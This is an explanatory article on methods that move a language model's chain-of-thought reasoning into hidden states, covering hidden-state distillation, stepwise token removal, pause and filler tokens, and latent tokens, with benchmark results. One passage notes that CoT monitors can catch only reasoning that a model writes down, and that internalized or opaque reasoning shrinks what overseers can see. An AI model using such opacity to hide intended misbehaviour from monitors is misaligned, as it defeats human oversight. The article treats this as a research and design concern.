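# Internalizing chain-of-thought: distillation, stepwise removal, pause tokens and filler tokens

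## How a model reasons in text and between its layers

Chain-of-thought (CoT) is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Internalization trains the model to do this reasoning in the numbers that pass between its layers, so that it answers with fewer written steps or none. Related methods keep the extra length but fill it with meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, so that the model can do more computation before it answers. How much written reasoning these methods can remove depends on what a model can work out between one written token and the next.

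### From a line of text to the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which may be words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Each time the model runs, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software uses these probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Repeating this loop many times produces a long answer, including any chain-of-thought.

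Nearly all leading models are transformers, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes as stacks of layers. At the bottom, a table turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector then passes through the layers, of which GPT-3 had as many as 96. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward block works on one position by itself. Each block adds its output to the vector. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state, and the running sum of these additions up the layers is called the residual stream. At the top, a last step converts the hidden state at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. One run from bottom to top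 is called a forward pass.

Attention is the only part of the model that connects one position with another. At each position, an attention head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors at that position and every earlier one. Keys that match the query better get larger weights. The head then multiplies the value vector at each of these positions by its weight and adds the sum to the current position's hidden state. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the word "bank". Its starting vector carries no context, but when "water", "mud" and "fish" are nearby, attention adds the information that marks it as a riverbank.

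At each layer, attention lets a position use only the outputs of the layer below, at that position and earlier ones. So during a forward pass, information can move forward through the text and up through the layers, but never back down.

Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so its keys and values stay the same when more text arrives, and the system can store them in a KV cache instead of computing them again. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) divides the work of answering a request into two phases based on how the model uses this cache. During prefill, the model processes the prompt's tokens together and fills the cache. During decode, it produces one token per step, each time reading the whole cache and adding one new entry per layer. For a model of about 70 billion parameters, the cache takes roughly 320 kibibytes per token.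 If such a model writes 32,000 tokens after a prompt of 128,000, the hardware has to read about 1.5 petabytes of cached data in total.

Written reasoning is slow because the model must generate tokens one at a time and read the cache again for each one. If a row of dots is fixed in advance, the model can process all the dots at once, like the rest of the prompt.

### What the written steps do

To calculate 12 × 34, a model that answers at once must produce 408 straight from the question. A model with chain-of-thought can first write the partial products, 48 and 360, and then add them. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) distinguish two functions of these steps. During training, the steps provide supervision by giving the model a target for each stage of the calculation as well as the final answer, which makes the method easier to learn. During use, they serve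 as a scratchpad, so the model can read 48 and 360 back from its own text instead of holding both in its hidden states.

A model needs written reasoning steps as supervision only while it trains, and it might not need them as a scratchpad if its hidden states can hold the intermediate results. The idea behind internalization is that a developer could then teach the model with written steps and later run it without them.

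Such methods have a large gap to close. The same researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) on about 808,000 multiplication problems for each size of number. Without written steps, it got 29% of problems right with pairs of four-digit numbers and 1% with pairs of five-digit numbers. With written steps, it got every problem right even at nine digits, where the typical chain was 246 tokens long. GPT-4, which they prompted but did not fine-tune, solved 91% of a set of grade-school word problems with chain-of-thought and 44% without. The GPT-2 comparison does not show whether the written steps helped more as supervision in training or as a scratchpad in use, because the model without steps had neither.

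*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) uses x for the question, z for the intermediate steps and y for the answer.

- With no-CoT, the model learns P(y | x), the probability of the answer given the question, from pairs of questions and answers. The steps z appear nowhere.
- With explicit CoT, the model learns P(z | x) P(y | x, z). It first produces steps from the question, then an answer from the question and the steps together.
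- With implicit CoT, the model sees z during training but does not write it in use. Hidden states, written ẑ, take its place, and the answer's probability becomes P(y | x) ≈ ∫ P(ẑ | x) P(y | x, ẑ) dẑ, an average over the hidden traces that the question might give rise to.

In use, a no-CoT model and an implicit CoT model both take a question and output only an answer. They differ in how they were trained, which nobody can tell from the output. "No-CoT" is also used more loosely for any test in which a model must answer immediately, whatever its training, including tests of frontier models that normally reason at length.

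In their survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2025) define implicit reasoning more broadly, as any multi-step computation that leaves no written trace. They also note that people can check written steps for errors directly, but checking hidden steps requires indirect methods, such as training a small classifier to detect an intermediate result in the hidden states.

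### Work that splits and work that queues

Whether hidden states can replace a scratchpad depends on the kind of work. Two small exercises with the same four multiplications illustrate the difference. The first is to compute 3×3 + 9×9 + 4×4 + 16×16. This work is parallel because the question gives all the factors, so four people could each compute one product at the same time and then add the results to get 362.

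The second exercise is to start with 3 and square it four times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77. This gives 9, then 4 (since 81 leaves 4), then 16, then 25 (since 256 leaves 25). The multiplications are the same as in the first exercise, but now the question gives only the 3. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so three extra helpers would have nothing to do. This is serial work, and its serial depth is the number of steps that must be done one after another for this reason. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) makes the same contrast with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle many blanks can be filled independently, while in a hard one each blank depends on others, so more processors speed up only the easy kind.

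A transformer processes all positions in a layer at the same time, so it can do thousands of computations in parallel on a long text. It can do far fewer serial steps in one forward pass, because only the layers run one after another, and their number is fixed. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, put the limit on serial steps at the number of layers without chain-of-thought, and show that it rises to T with T written steps. They also trained small transformers on parallel and serial tasks. A single layer was enough to tell whether a sum of zeros and ones is odd or even, which can be computed in parallel. For repeated squaring and for applying a long series of permutations in order, models that answered directly needed many layers or failed, while models that wrote their steps succeeded with few layers.

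A written token carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom, where the next forward pass can start from it. A filler token fixed in advance only adds hidden states beside the existing ones, and later positions can read these only from a higher layer. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe a longer input as making the computation wider, while only producing a token and feeding it back makes it deeper.

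Suppose a model has enough layers for two squarings in one pass. If it writes down the 4, its next pass can start from there and reach 25. If it gets a hundred dots instead, each dot passes through the same layers, so the model still can't get past two squarings. The dots might well help in the first exercise, because the hidden states above four of them could each work out one product, and the answer's position could then collect all four.

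The limit is looser in practice than this picture suggests. One layer may do more than one of the steps a person would write down, and a model that has seen enough examples with the number 77 could memorise the table. Liu and colleagues concede that a problem can be serial in general even when most of the cases people encounter have a shortcut. The architecture does rule out a sufficiently long chain of steps without shortcuts. Complexity theory defines that limit exactly, and *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) expresses it as a number for particular models.

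### How written steps disappear

Researchers have removed the written steps in three ways. One is distillation, which trains one model to copy another's internal states. In a 2023 version, Deng and colleagues had a teacher model write out its reasoning. They then trained an emulator to predict some of the teacher's hidden states from the question alone, and a student to answer from those predicted states. They call the teacher's token-by-token reasoning "horizontal" and the layer-by-layer reasoning that replaces it "vertical".

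Gradual removal needs no second model. In 2024, Deng and colleagues started with a model that could already write the full chain of thought. They deleted the chain's tokens from the front, a few at a time, and trained the model further after each deletion. In their example, 12 × 34, the chain shrinks over six stages until only the question and the answer remain. If the model cannot internalize the whole chain, training can stop early, leaving a shorter chain for the model to write.

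With pause and filler tokens, the model still processes tokens between the question and the answer, but those tokens contain no written reasoning. In *Think Before You Speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) added a learned pause token to the vocabulary. Ordinarily, a model that has read K tokens computes K vectors in each layer before it produces the next token. With M pause tokens after the question, it computes K + M, and the software ignores the model's outputs until it has read the last pause token. Filler tokens serve the same purpose but are ordinary symbols. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) used repeated dots, more to test whether a model can carry out a computation that its text doesn't reveal than to improve scores.

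Distillation and gradual removal have to fit the reasoning into the model's existing layers, so they work only if the chain is short enough for those layers or has a shortcut that training can find. Pause and filler tokens add width, which helps if the steps can run in parallel. None of these methods restores the path from the top layer back to the bottom that written reasoning tokens provide. Related methods restore it with latent tokens, which are hidden vectors fed back to the model as its next input in place of written tokens. This allows long serial reasoning without text.

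Developers shorten the written reasoning to save time and money. On nine-digit multiplication, the GPT-2 model that Deng and colleagues trained by gradual removal answered about 11 times faster than the one that wrote its steps, with 99% accuracy against 100%. Accuracy dropped more on grade-school word problems, where a larger model, Mistral 7B, fell from 68% to 51%. But safety researchers use the written steps to check for misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommend CoT monitors, automated systems that read a model's reasoning and flag signs of intended misbehaviour. These monitors can catch only what the model writes. The dispute has since reached the design of commercial models. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026)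 want developers to report how much serial computation their models can do between readable tokens. They note that OpenAI's chief scientist, answering concerns about the architecture of the company's model Astra, put the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

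## Distilling written reasoning into hidden states

Ordinary distillation trains a student model to produce the same outputs as a teacher. This does not remove written reasoning, because the teacher's outputs include the steps the student is supposed to leave out. Researchers have instead trained students to match the teacher's hidden states, its final answers alone, or its next-token probabilities when its own reasoning is in context.

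### Copying the teacher's hidden states

The teacher in Deng and colleagues' 2023 method is a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write its reasoning steps and then its answer. With L layers and T tokens of reasoning, it produces an L × T grid of hidden states. The student does not see the written steps, so its training begins with hidden states from this grid instead.

The whole grid would be too much, because another model must later predict these states in a single forward pass, with one vector to spare at each layer. The researchers therefore took L vectors, one per layer, along the diagonal of the grid. At layer l they took the state at token

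t_l = min(⌊1 + Δ(l − 1)⌋, T),

where Δ sets how many tokens to move along for each layer up. For multiplication they used Δ = (T − 1)/(L − 1), so the diagonal runs from the bottom layer at the first token to the top layer at the last token. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, and the typical chain for a four-digit multiplication is 47 tokens long. That gives Δ = 2, so the selection takes every second token, one layer higher each time.

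The prediction gets gradually harder along the diagonal. The lowest vector depends on only one token of the chain and one layer of computation, while the highest should hold enough information for the teacher to begin its answer. On four-digit multiplication with GPT-2 Small, the diagonal gave 100% accuracy on validation problems, while a single row or column of the grid gave between 30% and 84%.

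Training then has three stages.

1. The student learns to answer from the teacher's states. The selected vectors pass through a small trainable network and replace the student's own hidden states just after the question, layer by layer. The teacher's weights stay fixed.
2. An emulator, which is another GPT-2 of the same depth, learns to predict the selected vectors from the question alone. After this, nobody needs to run the teacher.
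3. The emulator's predictions go into the student, and the researchers train the joined system to give the correct answer.

For multiplication, the emulator minimises the squared error Σ_l ‖z_l − ẑ_l‖², where z_l is the teacher's vector at layer l and ẑ_l is the emulator's prediction of it. This works because the training data always list the partial products in the same order, so each question has only one correct set of vectors.

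A word problem can have more than one valid written solution. If Asumi has 30 history books and 25 literature books, the teacher might write the total as 30 + 25 or 25 + 30, and the two produce different hidden states, z⁽¹⁾ and z⁽²⁾. The question doesn't determine which one the emulator should predict. If both are equally common, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is their average, (z⁽¹⁾ + z⁽²⁾)/2, which matches neither solution.

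Deng and colleagues repaired this with a mixture. At each layer, the emulator first predicts which token the teacher wrote at that point, and then predicts a vector to go with that token. The loss becomes

Σ_l ½‖z_l − f(h_l, c_l)‖² − log P(c_l = the teacher's token),

where h_l is the emulator's own hidden state, c_l is the chosen component of the mixture and f produces the vector for it. In the example, the component for "30" learns z⁽¹⁾ and the component for "25" learns z⁽²⁾, so the emulator no longer has to average them. The researchers tied components to tokens because an unguided mixture tended to use only a few of its components. With GPT-2 Small, the mixture raised validation accuracy on word problems from 11% to 20%.

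The third stage uses only questions and answers, so nothing keeps the hidden vectors close to the teacher's. Removing this constraint raised GPT-2 Medium's validation accuracy on word problems from roughly 10% to 22%, but it also made the vectors unreadable. Since each component of the mixture stands for a token, the researchers could print the emulator's predictions as text. Before joint training, the printout for one problem was "10\*2=20 10+20=30", the correct steps. Afterwards it was a string of unrelated words and word fragments.

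### What the first method gained

This method trains the model on written steps but doesn't have it write them when answering, so the results help separate the benefit of supervision from the benefit of a scratchpad. On five-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Medium got 2% right after training on answers alone, 96% with the distilled hidden states and 100% with written steps. So for this task, nearly all the benefit of the steps came from supervision. The comparison is not quite fair, since the distilled system has two 24-layer models and some added parts. But GPT-2 Large, with 36 layers, got only 1% after training on answers alone, so extra depth would not have been enough.

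The supervision may make training more efficient without being necessary. Deng and colleagues mention that another group trained a 2-billion-parameter model to about 90% accuracy on five-digit multiplication without written steps, using a curriculum of 50 million examples.

GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, got 97% on four-digit problems with the distilled states but only 10% on five-digit ones. Deng and colleagues suggest that it has too few layers for the longer calculation, which would be expected if depth limits the number of serial steps. But GPT-2 Small is also narrower than GPT-2 Medium, so the result does not isolate the effect of depth.

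The method did much worse on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. GPT-2 Medium reached 22% accuracy, compared with 17% after training on answers alone and 44% with written steps. Even this result required about 378,000 training problems, most of them generated by GPT-4, and a teacher that wrote only equations so that the length of its chain was closer to the number of layers. However, the method ran at 66% of the speed of a model that answers directly, compared with 8% for the model with written steps.

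### One model as both teacher and student

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) removed the separate emulator and gave the student latent tokens. After the question, the student's top hidden state passes through a small network and becomes the next input, with no word chosen in between. This happens six times before the student writes its answer, so the reasoning no longer has to fit into one forward pass.

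A single set of weights plays both roles. In the teacher task, the model reads a question and learns to write the steps and the answer. In the student task, it reads the same question, produces six latent tokens and learns to write the answer. A third term in the loss connects the two:

L = α L_teacher + β L_student + γ L_KD,

L_KD = (1/M) Σ_l |sg[h_teacher^l] − h_student^l|.

The first two terms are ordinary next-token losses, and α, β and γ are weights. In the third term, h^l is the hidden state at layer l, M is the number of layers, and sg ("stop gradient") means that training moves the student's state toward the teacher's, not the reverse.

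The third term compares hidden states only at the colon in "The answer is:", which comes just before the answer in both tasks. In the teacher task, attention at the colon can draw on every written step, so the hidden state there differs from the state without steps by whatever the steps contributed. Shen and colleagues derive this for a simplified form of attention, in which the steps add a separate term to the state. If the student can reach the same state at the colon, it should be able to give the same answer. The third term does not constrain how the student reaches that state, so no particular latent token has to encode 30 + 25 rather than 25 + 30.

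The researchers deleted the last written step from the training chains because it usually contains the answer. With that step present, the teacher could copy the answer at the colon, and its hidden state there would hold little information about the earlier steps. When the researchers left the step in, GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 31.7%.

Another test removed the alignment at the colon and kept everything else. Accuracy dropped to 24.5%, not far above the 19.1% of a model trained on answers alone. So six latent tokens help a model little without guidance on how to use them, even when the same weights are learning to write correct steps for the same questions.

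With the full method, GPT-2 Small scored 43.7% on GSM8K, against 44.1% for the version that writes its steps, and took about a third as long per problem. No earlier latent method had come this close on GSM8K. The gap was wider for the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.2, at 55.6% against 61.6%. In *SIM-CoT*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) later ran CODI on larger LLaMA models and found 60.8% against 71.5% at 3 billion parameters and 61.1% against 71.7% at 8 billion. The close match on GPT-2 seems partly due to how poorly GPT-2 reasons in writing.

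Adding more latent tokens did not close the gap. In Shen and colleagues' tests, accuracy peaked at six tokens and then declined. They attribute this partly to the problems, most of which need no more than six steps, and partly to the difficulty of training a longer hidden sequence when corrections come only from its end.

### Giving each latent token its own step

Wei and colleagues studied this difficulty in Coconut, an earlier method that replaces written steps with latent tokens in stages. Accuracy generally improved as they raised the number of latent tokens from one to four, but it collapsed to 12.5% at five. The latent vectors in the collapsed model had become almost identical to one another. When the researchers converted each vector to its nearest vocabulary token, the results were mostly numbers. Operators such as plus and minus, which the model needs to combine the numbers, had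 nearly disappeared.

Their explanation is that the training signal is too coarse. Coconut learns from the text that follows the latent tokens and CODI from the state at the colon, and neither assigns a particular step to a particular latent token. SIM-CoT adds a signal for each one. During training, a second model, the decoder, receives a single latent vector z_k and has to write out the k-th step of the solution. The added loss is

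L_step = −Σ_k Σ_t log p(y_{k,t} | z_k, y_{k,<t}),

where y_{k,t} is the t-th token of step k. Take a problem whose steps are 12 × 3 = 36, 9 × 2 = 18, 17 × 2 = 34 and 36 + 18 + 34 = 88. The decoder sees neither the question nor the other latent tokens, so it can write "12 × 3 = 36" only if the first vector contains that step. Its errors feed back into the main model and push the information into the vector. After training the developer discards the decoder, so the finished model runs as fast as before.

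On GPT-2, SIM-CoT helped Coconut more than CODI. It raised Coconut by 8.2 points to 44.8%, above the 42.7% of the model with written steps. SIM-CoT also kept training stable with more latent tokens. CODI, which already had a stronger training signal, gained only 0.6 points. On the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1, SIM-CoT raised CODI by 3.0 points to 64.1%, which is 7.6 points below the model with written steps.

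*LoRi* (Solgi, Tian and Zhang, 2026) matches statistics of the whole reasoning chain instead of individual steps. Solgi, Tian and Zhang found that the teacher's hidden states vary mostly along a few directions during reasoning. LoRi finds these directions once, from 128 problems, and projects the states of both teacher and student onto them. Training then matches the mean and covariance matrix of the student's five latent steps to those of the teacher's whole chain. These statistics can be compared whatever the length of the chain. A further loss term aligns the two models just before the answer, much as CODI does.

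The table shows GSM8K accuracy in percent. The CODI figures for the two larger models come from Wei and colleagues, and each remaining row comes from the paper that introduced its method.

| Method | Model | Trained on answers alone | Hidden reasoning | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator and student (2023) | GPT-2 Medium | 17 | 22 | 44 |
| CODI | GPT-2 Small | 19.1 | 43.7 | 44.1 |
| CODI | LLaMA 3.2 1B | 30.9 | 55.6 | 61.6 |
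| CODI | LLaMA 3.2 3B | 38.3 | 60.8 | 71.5 |
| CODI | LLaMA 3.1 8B | 39.5 | 61.1 | 71.7 |
| SIM-CoT with Coconut | GPT-2 | 19.1 | 44.8 | 42.7 |
| SIM-CoT with CODI | LLaMA 3.2 1B | 28.8 | 56.1 | 58.4 |
| SIM-CoT with CODI | LLaMA 3.2 3B | 38.3 | 62.3 | 71.5 |
| SIM-CoT with CODI | LLaMA 3.1 8B | 39.5 | 64.1 | 71.7 |
| LoRi | LLaMA 3.2 1B | 30.9 | 54.9 | 58.4 |
| LoRi | LLaMA 3.2 3B | 41.7 | 70.0 | 74.9 |
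| LoRi | LLaMA 3.1 8B | 39.5 | 79.3 | 76.6 |

LoRi's result on the 8-billion-parameter model is the best here for hidden reasoning, and it beats written steps on GSM8K. But GSM8K is an easy test for a model of that size. GSM8K-Hard keeps the same problems but uses larger numbers, which makes each calculation longer. On that test, LoRi scored 26.1% and written steps scored 34.3%. At 3 billion parameters, the scores were 21.9% and 32.5%.

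The harder test, GSM8K-Hard, also shows how much these comparisons depend on the baseline. Wei and colleagues reported near parity for the 8-billion-parameter model, with 16.3% for SIM-CoT and 16.5% for written steps. Solgi and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model to write its steps and got 34.3%, about twice as high. The near parity was probably due more to a weak written-reasoning baseline than to strong hidden reasoning.

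All four methods concentrate on arithmetic, partly because written reasoning offers less to distil on other tasks. Solgi and colleagues found that LLaMA 3.2 1B did worse on coding and common-sense questions when fine-tuned to write out its reasoning than when fine-tuned to answer directly. These results therefore don't show how well hidden reasoning would replace long written chains in a model that needs them for code.

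### Training on the answers alone

This machinery would be unnecessary if a student could learn from the teacher's answers alone. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested that idea in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*. In psychology, System 1 is fast, automatic thinking and System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking. They use System 2 to mean any procedure in which a model writes intermediate text before it answers.

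They ran such procedures on questions without known answers, discarded the intermediate text and fine-tuned Llama-2-70B-chat to go straight from question to answer. Since some of the answers would be wrong, they kept only those the procedure gave consistently. They judged consistency by a majority vote over repeated attempts for some tasks, and for others by whether the answer stayed the same after a change that should make no difference, such as swapping the order of two options.

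Several tasks transferred well:

- Joining the last letters of a list of words. The model got 30% right when it answered directly and 44.5% when it first rephrased the question. After distillation it got 98%, from a training set of just 200 examples.
- Working out whether a coin is still heads up after several people flip it or leave it alone. Accuracy rose from 56% to 76%, close to the 77% of the rephrasing procedure.
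- Answering a question that contains a misleading opinion. The distilled model did about as well as a procedure that first rewrites the question to remove the opinion.
- Judging which of two chatbot replies is better. The distilled judge wrote only four tokens, yet agreed with human raters more often than the procedure that had taught it, which scores the replies on several criteria and then merges the scores.

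The model distilled from chain-of-thought on GSM8K did poorly under every sampling setting that the researchers tried. The training set may partly explain this, since it had only 7,461 examples and just 57% of their answers were correct. Better data would help, but apparently not enough. The "answers alone" column in the table above reports essentially the same experiment with about 50 times as many problems and cleaner answers, most of which GPT-4 had generated. The 8-billion-parameter LLaMA still reached only 39.5%. Supervision from hidden states raised the same model to between 61% and 79%.

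The tasks that transferred can all be done in parallel. Each last letter can be found without the others, the state of the coin depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even, and the judging procedure is designed to score each criterion separately. A word problem, by contrast, often requires steps that depend on earlier ones. One failure is weak evidence for a general rule, but it is what the limit on serial steps would predict.

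### Hiding part of the reasoning from the student

A teacher model with its own reasoning in context assigns a probability to every possible next token, and these probabilities carry more information than the answer alone. In *Masked Distillation*, Kalwar, Palod and Kambhampati test them as a training target. The teacher is Qwen3-4B, which reasons at length, and the student is the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B. The tasks are GSM8K and Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target number. During training, the student receives either all of the teacher's reasoning or a budget of 0, 100 or 1,000 tokens of it. The researchers also compare training on text the teacher wrote with training on the student's own attempts.

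A larger study from the same group, Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Self-Distillation*, uses copies of one model for both roles. The teacher sees the question and the first part of a reasoning trace that led to a correct answer. The student sees only the question and has its thinking mode switched off. It writes a response, and at each token training moves its probabilities q toward the teacher's probabilities p by minimising the reverse KL divergence,

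Σ_v q(v) log(q(v)/p(v)),

where v runs over the vocabulary. This loss is high when the student favours tokens that the teacher finds unlikely, but low when it simply ignores some of the teacher's options. Given 30 + 25 and 25 + 30, a student can settle on one of them, whereas squared error would push it toward the average.

The researchers vary α, the fraction of the trace that only the teacher sees. With α = 0.3, the teacher continues from the first 30% of the reasoning, and the student learns to produce the same continuation without having read that part. With α = 1, the student should skip the trace and write only the solution.

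With the whole trace hidden, the trained Qwen3-4B student scored 91.4% on GSM8K with an average of 302 tokens, while the teacher scored 94.2% with 2,332. But before any training, the same model with thinking switched off already scored 86.1% with 258 tokens. Three hundred tokens are enough to work through a grade-school problem, so the student may well have still been reasoning in text, within its solution. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, the student scored 17.8% and the teacher 61.1%. The untrained model with thinking off had scored 18.9%, so training on grade-school problems had not internalized any of the harder reasoning.

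Graph colouring is a cleaner test because the solution is just a list of colours, which leaves no room for working. The model has to colour a network of ten points so that no two connected points match. With the whole trace hidden, Qwen3-4B wrote about 67 tokens and got 11.5% right, compared with 91.9% for the teacher. Even the untrained model with thinking off got 29.2%, by writing about 1,600 tokens.

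Kalwar and colleagues take this as a sign that full internalization is not feasible for graph colouring, but one of their own comparisons complicates the claim. They also used standard fine-tuning to train Qwen3-4B on questions and solutions with the trace removed, which is close to the answer-only recipe of Yu and colleagues. That model got 88.7% right with 68 tokens, so it can learn to colour small graphs without written reasoning, given the right training. This run was far longer, at 30,000 steps against 200. But accuracy fell to 11.4% on graphs of the same size that need six colours, and on GSM8K the model got nothing right and kept writing until it hit the token limit.

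Hiding only part of the trace worked much better. With 70% hidden, Qwen3-4B scored 97.5% on the original graphs using about half as many tokens as the teacher. On the six-colour graphs it scored 79.5%, compared with 45.4% for the teacher. A student trained the same way with nothing hidden scored 46.7% on the six-colour graphs, so the gain came from the hiding, not just from practice on graphs.

It is less clear that the missing reasoning now happens inside the model. As evidence, Kalwar and colleagues had GPT-5 mini grade the traces of the 8-billion-parameter version. It rated 94% to 100% of the partly hidden traces as starting abruptly, as if mid-thought, and none of the teacher's. The sample traces in the paper give mixed evidence. With 30% hidden, the trace starts in the middle, becomes confused, and begins again from the first point of the graph, so the model writes out the part it was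 supposed to have internalized. With 70% hidden, the trace opens by stating colours for eight of the ten points without explaining where they came from, and seven of those colours stay the same in the final answer.

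## Removing written steps one stage at a time

Kalwar and colleagues decided before training how much of the trace to hide. Stepwise Internalization, which Deng and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts with the full trace and gradually deletes tokens from the front during training.

### From 12 × 34 to 408 in seven stages

For 12 × 34, the written steps are the partial products 48 and 360, which add up to 408. The researchers write every number backwards, which makes the digits easier for the model to predict. The question becomes 2 1 × 4 3, the chain of thought becomes 8 4 + 0 6 3, and the answer becomes 8 0 4. The chain of thought has six tokens, and each stage of training removes one.

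| Stage | What the model writes before the answer 8 0 4 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 |
| 4 | 6 3 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 6 | nothing |

Stage 0 is ordinary training with written steps. Stage 1 removes the leading 8, but the model still needs it because the first digit of the answer is 8 + 0. The model therefore has to compute the 8 from the question and keep it in its hidden states. The rest of the chain is still written out, so this is the only new internal step. By Stage 3 the model has to compute all of 48 internally, and at Stage 6 it must answer without any written steps.

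If x is the question, z₁ to z_m are the tokens of the chain and y is the answer, the model minimises

−log P(y, z_{1+min(s(t), m):m} | x),

where s(t) is the number of tokens deleted by training step t. This is the usual next-token loss, applied to the answer and the remaining part of the chain. The minimum covers chains shorter than s(t), which simply disappear. The schedule is linear:

s(t) = ⌊Δt/T⌋.

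T is the number of training steps in one epoch (one pass through the data), and Δ is the number of tokens to remove per epoch. The researchers used Δ = 8. An epoch of about 808,000 problems in batches of 32 takes some 25,000 steps, so training removes one token roughly every 3,200 steps. Removing the 246-token chain for nine-digit multiplication takes 31 epochs.

Deng and colleagues compare each stage to context distillation, in which a model learns to give the same output after some text is removed from its context. Here, the removed text is a single token. Gradual removal also gives the model more room for hidden reasoning than their 2023 method, because the model can spread the reasoning across every position in the question instead of fitting it into one column of hidden states at the end.

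### Keeping the training stable

Each deletion changes the task abruptly, and this made early training runs unstable in two ways.

One problem was the optimizer, the procedure that uses errors to update the model's weights. The researchers used AdamW, which scales each update by a running average of recent squared gradients. Removing a token makes the gradients jump, but the average still reflects the old task, so the updates are the wrong size. The researchers therefore reset the optimizer's averages whenever they removed another token.

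The other problem was the jump in the loss itself. A model can fit the data perfectly with s tokens removed and still do badly with s + 1 removed, because it has never practised on the shorter chain. To soften the jump, the researchers added a random offset o to the schedule, so that the number of tokens removed is s(t) + o, with

P(o) ∝ exp(−λo) for o = 0, 1, 2, …

This is called removal smoothing. With λ = 4, the value used throughout, the offset is zero about 98% of the time. In the other 2%, the model trains on chains at least one token shorter than the schedule requires. A larger λ makes these extra removals rarer, and an infinite λ eliminates them.

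To see which parts of the method mattered, the researchers trained GPT-2 Small on seven-digit multiplication, where the typical chain has 148 tokens. Even with the full method, accuracy briefly fell to zero during training before it recovered. None of the altered versions fully recovered:

- Without removal smoothing, accuracy fell to zero after the schedule had removed about 50 tokens.
- Without the optimizer reset, accuracy held up for longer and then also fell to zero.
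- With 16 tokens removed per epoch instead of 8, training did not converge.
- With tokens removed from the end of the chain instead of the front, accuracy was much lower.

The researchers suspect that the end of the chain is harder to internalize because it depends on the earlier steps. Their code repository, *Internalize CoT Step by Step*, includes a sample chain for 3719 × 3349 that begins with 3719 × 9 = 33,471, 3719 × 40 = 148,760 and their running total, 182,231. The first product comes straight from the question, so the model can work on it at any position in the question. A late running total depends on all the earlier products. If training removes it first, the model must calculate it in the few positions between the remaining chain and the answer.

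Success also depended on the random seed. In two runs on nine-digit multiplication that differed only in seed, one model solved the task after its whole chain of thought was removed and the other failed. This may explain why the published accuracies do not fall steadily as the numbers get longer. GPT-2 Small got 95% at both five and seven digits but 99% at nine, and the repository lists a five-digit model with 100%.

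### What the method achieved in 2024

Stepwise removal succeeded most clearly on multiplication. GPT-2 Small reached 99% accuracy on nine-digit numbers and ran 11 times faster than with written steps, while the same model trained on answers alone scored 0%. Copying hidden states had got it to only 10% on five-digit numbers. GPT-4, which had no special training for the task, got none of the nine-digit problems right when prompted with five worked examples, even when it wrote out its steps.

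Deng and colleagues cite another group that had trained GPT-2 Small to do multiplication of up to 14 digits without intermediate steps, by mixing easier and harder problems rather than gradually removing steps. That method was specific to arithmetic, whereas gradual removal can in principle start from any chain of thought.

With eleven-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small could not internalize the whole chain, and its accuracy was zero once all the chain's tokens were removed. A partly internalized model from an earlier stage got 74% right and ran about four times as fast as the model with the full chain. The researchers also tried a chain arranged as a binary tree, which merges the partial products in pairs. That version got 95% right on nine-digit problems but also failed on eleven-digit ones.

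The results on GSM8K's grade-school word problems were much more mixed. The last column of the table shows how much gradual removal narrowed the gap between answers alone and written steps, as a share of the original gap.

| Model | Trained on answers alone (%) | Gradual removal (%) | Written steps (%) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13 | 30 | 41 | 61% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17 | 35 | 44 | 67% |
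| Phi-3 3.8B | 28 | 31 | 74 | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 51 | 68 | 43% |

Mistral 7B's 51% was the best result at the time for a model that wrote no steps, and it beat the 44% that GPT-4 scored when prompted to answer directly. Phi-3, however, gained almost nothing. It scored only one point more than GPT-2 Small, although it is about 30 times the size and did far better when it could write steps. A bad run may explain part of this, since the random seed mattered so much in multiplication. Still, the two larger models lost more from giving up written steps than the two GPT-2 models did, as also happened with CODI.

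Chain length does not explain the difference between the two tasks. The GSM8K chains contained only equations and were typically about 20 tokens long, while the nine-digit multiplication chains had 246 tokens. GPT-2 Small internalized the multiplication chains almost perfectly but lost a quarter of its accuracy on GSM8K without the written equations.

### Why it helps to remove steps slowly

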